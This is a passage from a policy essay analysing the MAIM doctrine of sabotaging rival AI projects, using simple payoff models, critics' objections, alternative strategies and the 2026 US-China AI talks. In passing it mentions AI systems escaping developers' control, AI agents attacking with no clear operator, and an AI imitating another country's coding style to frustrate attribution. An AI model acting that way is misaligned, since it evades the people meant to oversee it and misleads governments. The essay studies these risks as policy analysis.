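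### What a developer loses if rivals stop it

The most basic objection came from RAND about a week after the MAIM paper appeared. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that a state that halts its own AI development faces "essentially the same costs" as the victim of a maiming attack, because it loses the programme either way. If so, the threat gives the state very little reason to stop, and it might as well continue and risk an attack.

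A simple model shows how much depends on this claim. Suppose that a state that races gains G if its project succeeds and loses L if rivals disable it, with both amounts measured against what it would have had by holding back. If q is the chance that rivals disable the project, racing pays when:

(1 − q)G > qL, which is the same as q < G/(G + L)

The RAND objection is, in effect, that L is close to zero. The table uses made-up numbers, with G set at 80. Its last column adds a 10 per cent chance that a project nobody disables escapes its developer's control, at a loss of 400. This reduces the average value of such a project from 80 to 32.

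| Loss if disabled (L) | Racing pays if the chance of disablement is below | The same, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 80% | 62% |
| 320 | 20% | 9% |

When L is zero, racing makes sense unless failure is certain. When L is 20, the rival still needs an 80 per cent chance of success to deter the project. The risk of losing control reduces the chance the rival needs, and if leaders put that risk above one in six, racing stops making sense even without a threat. Leaders who dismiss the risk are therefore the hardest to deter, and they are also the ones their rivals have the most reason to fear.

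L is probably above zero for a serious attack. Under MAIM, states that stop voluntarily would give up their bids for superintelligence but keep the rest of their AI industries, while an attack on datacentres would destroy ordinary business as well. But L could also be negative. A state that races until a rival interrupts it keeps what its researchers have learned, and may end up better off than if it had never started. In that case, racing is the better choice however likely sabotage is. The objection is therefore strongest against mild, covert sabotage, the kind MAIM's supporters expect first.

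Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the size of the prize. He doubts that the prospect of a delay would discourage a state that believes it is competing for world dominance or its own survival. G also depends on what the state expects its rival to do. Suppose a state is certain to be dominated by its rival, at a loss of 320, if it holds back or if it races and is disabled. The gain from racing then rises from 80 to 400. Even if L is 320, racing pays unless the chance of being disabled is above 56 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before. For the threat to deter, each side would have to believe that the other was deterred too.

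Abecassis also gives a reason to think the threat could work. Leaders often avoid risks, so they might refuse to put a huge investment into a project that would probably fail, even if its average payoff looked good. But he thinks fear or ambition could make them bolder. Private companies do most of the work, and a government might also let them continue because it worried that interfering would ruin its chance of winning.

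He adds some evidence from tabletop exercises in which players act out an AI race. The American and Chinese teams have commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both have kept racing afterwards, though they progressed more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small. The rules of a game also partly determine how well sabotage works.

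### How the threat could cost more

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. They consider a rival determined to race at all costs. Other states would gradually escalate their sabotage, showing that they were increasingly worried and willing to go further. They would reserve their strongest threats for the most dangerous methods, especially intelligence recursion, to push the rival towards safer ones. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked, leaving less for research. If it ignored requests for inspections and negotiations and fortified its project, it would confirm its hostile intentions.

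In the model, the developer bears the cost of protection whether the project succeeds or fails, so that cost reduces the gain and increases the loss. If G is 80 and L is 20, spending 10 on protection lowers the chance of disablement at which the developer would give up from 80 to 70 per cent. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. If the same spending cut the chance of disablement from 85 to 60 per cent, a developer that would otherwise have given up would find racing worthwhile. Because protection can restore the incentive to race in this way, the proposed ban on fortification is very important to MAIM.

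Fortification is also poor evidence of hostile intent, because a prudent company might protect itself against thieves and terrorists in much the same way. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends hardening and dispersing AI infrastructure to make attacks less tempting. If a developer took this advice, a government following MAIM could see the developer as belligerent.

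Even if the RAND objection is right, slowing a dangerous project would still be worth something. But a government that slows a determined rival has not deterred it, and must keep attacking to maintain the delay. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to work in practice, because they doubt that any state would race at all costs if it anticipated the full range of responses.

In the model, wider threats make the largest difference. Raising the loss L from 20 to 320 lowers the chance of disablement needed to deter from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Losses that large would probably have to include assets unrelated to AI, or the damage from a wider war. The reply therefore works best when MAIM moves from denial towards punishment, a change that Abecassis considers much more dangerous.

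### Whether a state would carry out the threat

A developer will ignore even a severe threat if it thinks its rival would never carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the attacks MAIM relies on might themselves be deterred. They read America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review as a warning that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. A missile attack on a datacentre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

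Delaney writes in his later essay that China apparently has no way to fire conventional long-range missiles at the United States and let the Americans know that the warheads are not nuclear. An attack meant to be limited could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war while the missiles were still in the air.

Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That is a strong objection to bombing every important datacentre, but other attacks involve fewer targets. In the strike model described earlier, causing a delay of years required hitting several dozen. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced AI hardware for months or years. But much of that supply comes from Taiwan, where an attack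 might start the war the attacker wanted to avoid.

A government deciding whether to carry out its threat would have to weigh the danger of domination by a rival against the danger of nuclear war. If it thought the two equally bad, an attack would make sense only if it reduced the chance of domination by more than it raised the chance of nuclear war. A cyberattack that cut the first by ten percentage points and raised the second by one would meet that test, but a bombing campaign that cut the first by 30 points and raised the second by 40 would not. These figures are invented, but a difference of this kind could explain why the threat of mild sabotage is believable and the threat of bombing much less so. The problem for MAIM is that mild sabotage also harms the developer least, so the threat of it is a weaker deterrent.

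Supporters answer part of this well by pointing out that a state can make a threat that carries some risk of nuclear war without wanting one. If a nuclear crisis works like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, the side with more at stake can win. A state that fears for its independence may accept more risk than one that merely hopes to dominate. Abecassis thinks that escalating step by step could also make a state's determination easier to believe. But the advantage of having more at stake disappears if the developer thinks its own survival depends on finishing first.

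Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM and instead promise massive retaliation for any maiming attack, protect its AI projects and make their progress hard to judge from outside. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines and an agreed escalation ladder, and it would keep an American victory possible. But like the threat it answers, the promise may lack credibility, because an American president might not want to risk losing several cities over a disrupted training run. If both governments made such commitments publicly, each would find it harder to back down, which would be dangerous if neither had believed the other.

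### Whether MAIM needs retaliation or attribution

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that they think make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses a clear red line, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would very likely survive and reach their targets. The weapons don't act by themselves, and both sides understand all this in advance. Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM lacks four of these conditions: a clear red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding. They consider the other three uncertain for AI.

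Attribution, or working out who was responsible for an attack, could become especially hard. An advanced AI might imitate another country's coding style and methods. An attack might also come from a group of AI agents with no obvious operator. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom the victim would punish in that case.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the comparison is misleading. A state that acts before the dangerous project is complete doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. Its sabotage doesn't need to be traceable either, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason not to start, even if it couldn't identify the saboteur.

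They are right about what denial requires, because a company deciding whether to spend a hundred billion dollars on a project cares much more about the chance that someone will wreck it than about who that will be. But their answer doesn't cover retaliation by the developer's government, which might deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney raise that problem separately, and MAIM's structure doesn't remove it.

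Attribution also matters when sabotage is meant to send a message. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to show "rising discomfort" by escalating step by step. A developer can't respond to that discomfort, or offer to negotiate, if it doesn't know who sabotaged it. It might also blame the wrong country. If Russia secretly damaged an American project and Washington blamed China, the two leading AI powers could begin fighting over sabotage that neither had committed.

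### Hiding, hurrying and striking first

The threat of sabotage can change how a state races without stopping it. Barnett and Scher describe a hopeful scenario in which the threat alone would lead governments to police their own AI developers and avoid provocative work. To keep this stable, each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it, and they note that governments could deliberately improve both abilities. However, a state that discovered its rival rehearsing sabotage might think an attack was coming.

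A government can also avoid provoking rivals by hiding its project. Delaney writes that if Washington thought China would probably attack and that the United States would then back down, Washington's best choice might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. Hiding the project lowers the risk that it will be disabled without reducing the prize. MAIM could therefore discourage governments from declaring a bid for superiority without discouraging them from making one.

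The threat could also fail against a state that moved fast enough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack.

Under the earlier model, this might encourage recklessness. Suppose that L is 20 and that rivals have a 5 per cent chance each month of disabling a project. A careful project takes two years and has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a loss of control. A hurried one takes a year and has a 12 per cent chance. Without any threat, the developer would choose the careful project, which is worth 32 on average, compared with 22 for the hurried one. With the threat, the careful project has a 71 per cent chance of being disabled and is no longer worth starting. The hurried project has a 46 per cent chance and is still worth starting, so the developer would choose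 the more dangerous project. If L were 320, neither would be worth starting, so a weak threat can be worse than a severe one that the developer believes.

The last danger is a first strike. In a commentary that Mazarr quotes, Rehman and colleagues imagined each side watching the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In his account, the Cold War superpowers avoided war with each other because neither could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to keep the peace.

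### Whether restraint can be an equilibrium

Some critics use game theory to argue that MAIM can't produce a stable outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Under mutual assured destruction, refraining from a nuclear attack is an equilibrium because attacking would almost certainly bring ruin. But if the prize for building superintelligence might be unlimited, these critics say, racing is better than restraint however poor the odds, and attacking a rival's project also looks better than cooperating.

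The model supports part of this argument, because the chance of disablement needed to deter a developer approaches 100 per cent as G grows. But treating the prize as unlimited has implausible consequences. It would also justify a nuclear first strike with a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing world domination, so nuclear deterrence couldn't work either. And if losing control were an unlimited loss, there would be no way to calculate whether racing was worthwhile, because both the possible gain and the possible loss would be infinite.

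With finite stakes, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium, because neither state gains by racing alone as long as each thinks its chance of being disabled is above the threshold. The objection shows that this balance is delicate. A new defence against cyberattack, or a rumour that the prize was larger than expected, could make racing look worthwhile to a state. Nuclear deterrence can withstand much larger changes of this kind because the expected punishment is so extreme.

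### Whether the race or the doctrine is to blame

As with false alarms, Hendrycks and Khoja blame the wider danger of escalation on the race for superintelligence, not on MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

The reply is convincing about some of the pressure to hurry. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but fear the other side's success even more. Either might launch an unfinished system to keep its rival from deploying one first, even if it didn't expect sabotage.

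The reply is less convincing about the danger of attack. A public doctrine leads developers to expect sabotage and gives armed forces a reason to prepare for it. It could also make attacking a datacentre seem normal to leaders who had never considered it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with a world in which states would attack anyway, without rules. If most governments would never have attacked otherwise, the doctrine creates a danger as well as proposing remedies for it.

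Suppose that MAIM halved the existing chance of an attack by preventing misunderstandings, but added five percentage points by making sabotage an accepted policy. A 40 per cent chance would fall to 25 per cent, but a 5 per cent chance would rise to 7.5 per cent. MAIM would reduce the risk only if the chance of an attack was already above 10 per cent.

Current evidence points towards the lower figure. Mazarr finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government yet seems to expect a sudden, decisive loss of power, and the RAND study of preventive attack rated the probability of war as low. This could change quickly if leaders came to believe that a recursion was near. Hendrycks and Khoja could therefore argue that governments should agree on rules beforehand, because a crisis would leave little time to do so. The lack of time is a good reason to begin talks and inspections early, but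 a weaker reason to threaten sabotage early, unless rivals would refuse to talk without the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja believe they would refuse, because states won't hurry to accept verification without a strong cause.

The wording of the threat may also matter. The people who proposed MAIM wrote in TIME that it was designed to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. That may reassure American readers, but a Chinese official reading it could conclude that China was supposed to stop while the United States kept its lead, which would make racing in secret more attractive.

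### Who would be the aggressor

Rehman and colleagues called the threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are only trying to preserve a balance of power. They add that other states could consider such a bid an act of war.

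A bid for dominance can threaten other states, and a threat to sabotage that bid is still coercion, even if justified. The disagreement is over whether a state may use force against another that is acquiring the means to dominate it but has not attacked anyone.

International law mostly forbids a state from using force to stop a rival's bid for AI superiority. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use or threat of force against other states, with an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite a standard from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time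 for deliberation. Few governments accept force against a danger that might develop later. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

An attack on an AI project would be hard to justify under the self-defence exception. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that no general rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one, so building a powerful system is not in itself an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, but a rival could be close to having that capability without being about to attack. The best legal argument for a maiming attack would be that a state may use force at its last opportunity to prevent a catastrophe, because afterwards it could no longer defend itself. Some lawyers interpret imminence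 this way, but the interpretation is controversial, and an attacker would need strong evidence that the opportunity was its last.

A declared bid would provide only part of that evidence. It could show that the bidder wanted dominance, but not that it was about to attack or close to success. The fear of losing control fits even less well, because an accident is not an armed attack.

International law would probably distinguish between kinds of sabotage. Bombing a datacentre would clearly be a use of force, while a cyberattack that caused little physical damage might not be, although it could still violate the victim's sovereignty. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be, so a government that publicly promised to bomb AI projects might break the law before attacking anything.

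Hendrycks and Khoja predict that norms will change as governments understand what superintelligence could do, and the law might eventually follow. Until then, a state that bombed an American project would give the United States a right to defend itself and to ask its allies for help. Some of those allies might have been alarmed by the project, since a loss of control would endanger them too, but they would find it much harder to oppose after an attack.

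## Other ways to lower the risk of attack

Besides threatening sabotage of their own, governments that fear an attack on an AI project can try to weaken one of the beliefs that would lead a rival to attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller says that a state can make its projects hard to damage, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival something better than what an attack would achieve. Wildeford and Delaney's promise of massive retaliation relies on a threat, while most other proposals rely on protection or reassurance, and a few are meant to change the race itself.

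| Alternative | Reason to attack that it tries to remove | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Fear that the winner will dominate everyone else | Pledges and visible restraint |
| Resilience | The gain from attacking | Dispersed, protected projects and better defences |
| Speed | The time in which a rival could attack or misjudge | A shorter and more open race |
| Sharing | The belief that the winner takes everything | Benefits for countries that don't finish first |
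| Agreement | The race itself | Limits that each side can check |

### Restraint and assurance

As an alternative to MAIM, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would make this commitment official doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate anyone. The two countries could also work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

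He adds three elements: better intelligence about AI projects and accidents, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and a large resilience programme ranging from protecting datacentres to preparing the public for disasters. He calls the combination Resilient Equilibrium.

The plan depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others. Biology may be too complicated for even a very intelligent system to master quickly, and people would still have to test discoveries and manufacture products. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one country could seize control of the others, and leaders who understood this would feel less pressure to strike. He accepts that a sudden threshold would change this conclusion, and that leaders who merely expected one might act on that belief.

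A pledge not to attack reassures a developer that fears sabotage, but a rival that fears domination needs a pledge not to dominate, which the commitment problem makes hard to believe. China might reasonably object that it would be giving up its threat of sabotage now in exchange for American restraint later. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

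Assurances can't bind a future victor, but they might still prevent an attack. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, Chinese leaders saw a one-in-four chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, and a war that did 1 unit of harm made sense only if the chance of a collapse in power exceeded one in six. They should therefore wait if they put the chance that a victorious United States would trample China below two in three. If they were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, they should wait only if they put that chance below one in six. Modest assurances could persuade a government that doubted the United States would win, but a government convinced that it was about to lose would need far stronger ones.

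This makes the investment in Mazarr's plan more reassuring than the pledges. A country that stays roughly level with its rival doesn't have to trust it. Both countries can aim for that, but they can't both aim for a commanding lead.

### Resilience

In nuclear planning, forces that can "ride out" a first strike don't need to launch before it lands. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. They aim for the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its long-term options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

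Making the industry resilient reduces what an attacker could gain. If a strike on several datacentres would delay an American laboratory by only a few weeks, China has little reason to risk a war by attacking.

A country that can counter a rival's AI weapons has less need to stop that rival from gaining AI superiority. In the earlier model, where the declining state starts with an even chance of winning and war costs 1, attacking makes sense only if waiting would reduce that chance below about 43 per cent. A state that could stay above that level with decoys, hidden launchers and better air defences would have no reason to attack, even if its rival had much better AI.

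China would object that a protected American project is just as threatening as an unprotected one and harder to stop. Construction would also take years, and Chinese leaders might decide to attack while they still could, since the target would get harder to hit each month. This is why the MAIM proposal would ban fortification.

Defenders of Rideout can reply that China could adopt the same strategy. Missile submarines helped stabilise the Cold War because both superpowers had them, so neither had to fear a disarming first strike. The comparison suggests that the order matters. If both countries built defences against AI weapons before hardening their datacentres, neither would remain exposed for long while its rival's project became safe. But an American government that thought it was ahead might not want to wait for China to build its defences.

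Rideout does much less to prevent loss of control. Walls and spare datacentres help protect a project from attack, but they don't help the developer control the system inside. Spreading a project across many sites might even make it harder for the developer to shut down. A rival that feared an accident more than an American victory would have almost as much reason to attack as before, though less hope of succeeding.

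### Speed

In her essay for the collection, Kreps argues for a faster, more open race to shorten the uncertain period before AGI. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself frighten others because they can't tell defence from preparation for attack. AI makes this worse. Inspectors could count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters, and companies do much of the work on their own schedules. Kreps compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

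She also thinks AGI could make crises safer once it exists. Governments might use it to predict how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Rival governments would need to share only some assumptions and formats to work from similar forecasts, not the systems themselves.

The earlier arithmetic on false alarms supports part of Kreps's case, because repeated checks on a harmless project eventually produce a false alarm. One would be close to certain over 15 years, the low end of her estimate of how long AGI will take to arrive.

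But hurrying also makes the shift in power steeper, and in the earlier model of a declining state, an attack was justified because the fall was sudden. A government that sped up would also look much more like it was bidding for dominance, which would confirm the fear that makes rivals consider an attack.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that companies already cut corners to keep up with competitors. In 2023, companies sometimes held back a new model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine one. He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if others did.

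Kreps wants a fast race that others can watch rather than a secret one. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results, computing capacity and energy use. She acknowledges that a country may lose by revealing its work while its rival hides, and suggests that each side open up in small steps that the other can verify.

Most of the benefit in this argument seems to come from openness, and a slow race could be open too. The case for speed also weakens if AGI is near. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If that is roughly right, the murky period will be short whether or not anyone hurries.

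### Sharing the benefits

Amodei's entente strategy offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that accept the coalition's terms. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simple model that helps to show what such an offer could change. In the model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. The winner receives a payoff A, and the loser receives B from adopting the technology later. Countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risk of hurrying. When the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

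Sharing raises B, which makes losing less painful. Suppose that hurrying when no one else does raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent but adds dangers equivalent to a loss of 10. If A is 100 and B is 20, the better odds are worth 20, so the country gains by hurrying. If sharing raises B to 80, the better odds are worth only 5, and the country does better at the normal pace.

Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, however, so even the loser gains from AGI. A government that expected the winner to dominate it might put B at −300. Hurrying would then be worth 100, and a promise of medicines and economic growth would barely affect the decision. China would also have to accept military inferiority before the benefits arrived, and the coalition could later withdraw them. The offer could reassure countries that already expected to finish behind and weren't afraid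 of the winner, but it is badly suited to China, whose fear matters most.

Supporters might answer that some Chinese leaders are probably less fearful than others, and that growing trade in AI would give both countries more to lose from a war. Their answer is more convincing if the benefits come early, before anyone has won, and in a form that the giver can't take back. For example, a country that has downloaded a published AI model can keep using it whatever happens to its relations with the developer.

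President Xi Jinping has made open sharing part of China's appeal to other countries. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he said in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". But terrorists can also download an openly published model. A company can also publish everything except its best system, which is the one a rival would worry about.

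American policy has moved in the opposite direction. In the week of the November 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas datacentres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### When agreement pays

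The offers described so far come from one side. An agreement would bind both sides, but each would have to believe that it would gain more by keeping the agreement than by breaking it.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, possible pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each strengthens the incentives to compete.

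The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate, since a player who cheats can expect punishment in later rounds. One possible explanation is that the winner of a race for a decisive advantage may be able to escape that punishment.

Root finds a way to lower the risk of attack only when he adds to his analysis dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and systems that don't do what their developers intend. These dangers could make it worthwhile for the two governments to cooperate on stopping the technology from spreading.

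A small example shows why shared danger matters. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes an arms race in which building a weapon costs 1, and a country that builds it alone can take 2 from the other. The table shows one country's payoffs, first in this race and then with a hypothetical shared danger added, in which the first project lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5 and a second lowers them by another 0.5.

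| This country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −2, or −3.5 with shared danger |
| Build | 1, or −0.5 with shared danger | −1, or −3 with shared danger |

Without the shared danger, a country does better to build whatever its rival does. The shared danger makes holding back the better choice if the rival also holds back, but a country should still build if it expects its rival to build. This second game is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, which game theorists often call a stag hunt.

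So cooperation makes sense only if the danger outweighs what a country could gain by building alone and each government believes that the other sees it that way too. A government that privately considers the danger small is still playing the first game, and will be tempted to sign an agreement and cheat.

Some influential people in the industry have become more worried. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM paper with two others and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 2026 essay that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. Neither sets government policy, and Trump has continued to call the technology "almost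 completely good".

Even governments that agree on the danger would struggle to check each other's AI work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would have reason to join, because members could win government contracts and outsiders might lose access to valuable markets.

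The cartel could help governments tell a weapon from an ordinary product. It would be less useful against a declared bid, because a project that automates AI research may look civilian until it succeeds.

### How an enforced halt differs from MAIM

Under an enforced halt, governments agree to stop AI development at some limit and act against anyone who exceeds it. Critics can fairly ask how this differs from MAIM, since both may end with an attack on a datacentre.

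Under MAIM, each government decides for itself which foreign projects are too threatening, while a halt would set the limit in advance and apply it to the enforcers as well. Because the United States would also have to stop, China would have less reason to see an American demand that it stop as a bid for dominance.

An agreed halt would also give governments clearer evidence of a violation. They could set the limit early, at large concentrations of chips, and send inspectors to check compliance. They could see at once if a country expelled the inspectors, whereas a spy might struggle to recognise the start of an intelligence recursion. They could also cut off chip supplies or impose other penalties before anyone considered force.

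None of this removes the hardest case, in which a nuclear power leaves the agreement and starts building. The others would then have to accept its project or escalate, and it would again be doubtful whether they would risk a nuclear war. The UN Security Council can lawfully authorise force, but the United States, China and Russia could each veto its use against themselves.

Supporters of a halt can still argue that it would make such a crisis rarer. A country that had stayed below an early limit would have further to go before it gained a decisive advantage, so its rivals would have more time to negotiate. The two approaches also become more alike if MAIM works as intended, with the threat of sabotage leading to inspections and eventually to joint supervision.

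David Manheim's *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026) suggests that a future superintelligence could itself help enforce a treaty. Manheim accepts that any treaty would be vulnerable to cheating, because the reward could be enormous. He therefore wants a widely endorsed public norm that cheats should lose more than they gain. A superintelligence that shared human values would have learned of this norm in training, and might refuse to reward the people who had built it by breaking an agreement.

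The idea is speculative, but it addresses what happens when ordinary promises fail because the winner has become too strong for other states to punish. Its weakness is that the winner might train the system to obey its owners and ignore the norm. Manheim replies that nobody could trust such a system, so building it would be self-defeating. But a government confident in its own engineers, the kind an agreement most needs to restrain, might not believe him.

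### Slowing down by choice

In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to scale up quickly, but in September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever others did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

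A slower pace would make each shift in power smaller and give governments longer to respond. But the evaluators would reassure China only if Chinese officials could see and trust their findings. American companies that slowed down alone would also risk losing their lead. A smaller lead would partly help to prevent an attack, because it would give China less to fear, but it would be a serious drawback for anyone who shares Amodei's earlier worry about a powerful autocracy. This probably explains why he also wanted global cooperation.

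### The US–China dialogue

The two governments began formal talks on AI the same month. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Within a week, both governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue". The American name can mislead because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general.

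In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings but warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

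If both countries kept to it, the understanding would make an AI system less likely to start or widen a war on its own, but it wouldn't weaken a human leader's reasons for ordering an attack on a rival's AI project. The incident channel is more relevant to that danger. A laboratory that lost control of a system could use it to warn the other country before its leaders mistook the result for a cyberattack, and a government that suspected sabotage could ask for an explanation before retaliating.

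The talks have not changed what either side can infer about American aims. Bessent insisted that the United States must stay ahead. Trump told the leaders at the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, an article for The Epoch Times, that Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China on 20 November and then repeated his slogan, "whoever wins SI wins". A Chinese official who worried in September about an American bid for dominance would have little reason to stop worrying.

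The dialogue may still lead to more, although sceptics can dismiss it as a courtesy between competitors. The United States and the Soviet Union also started small. They set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and didn't sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty until 1972. They remained rivals throughout, which is partly why the hotline was useful.

The AI channel is still much less developed than that comparison suggests. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs were the main unresolved issue.
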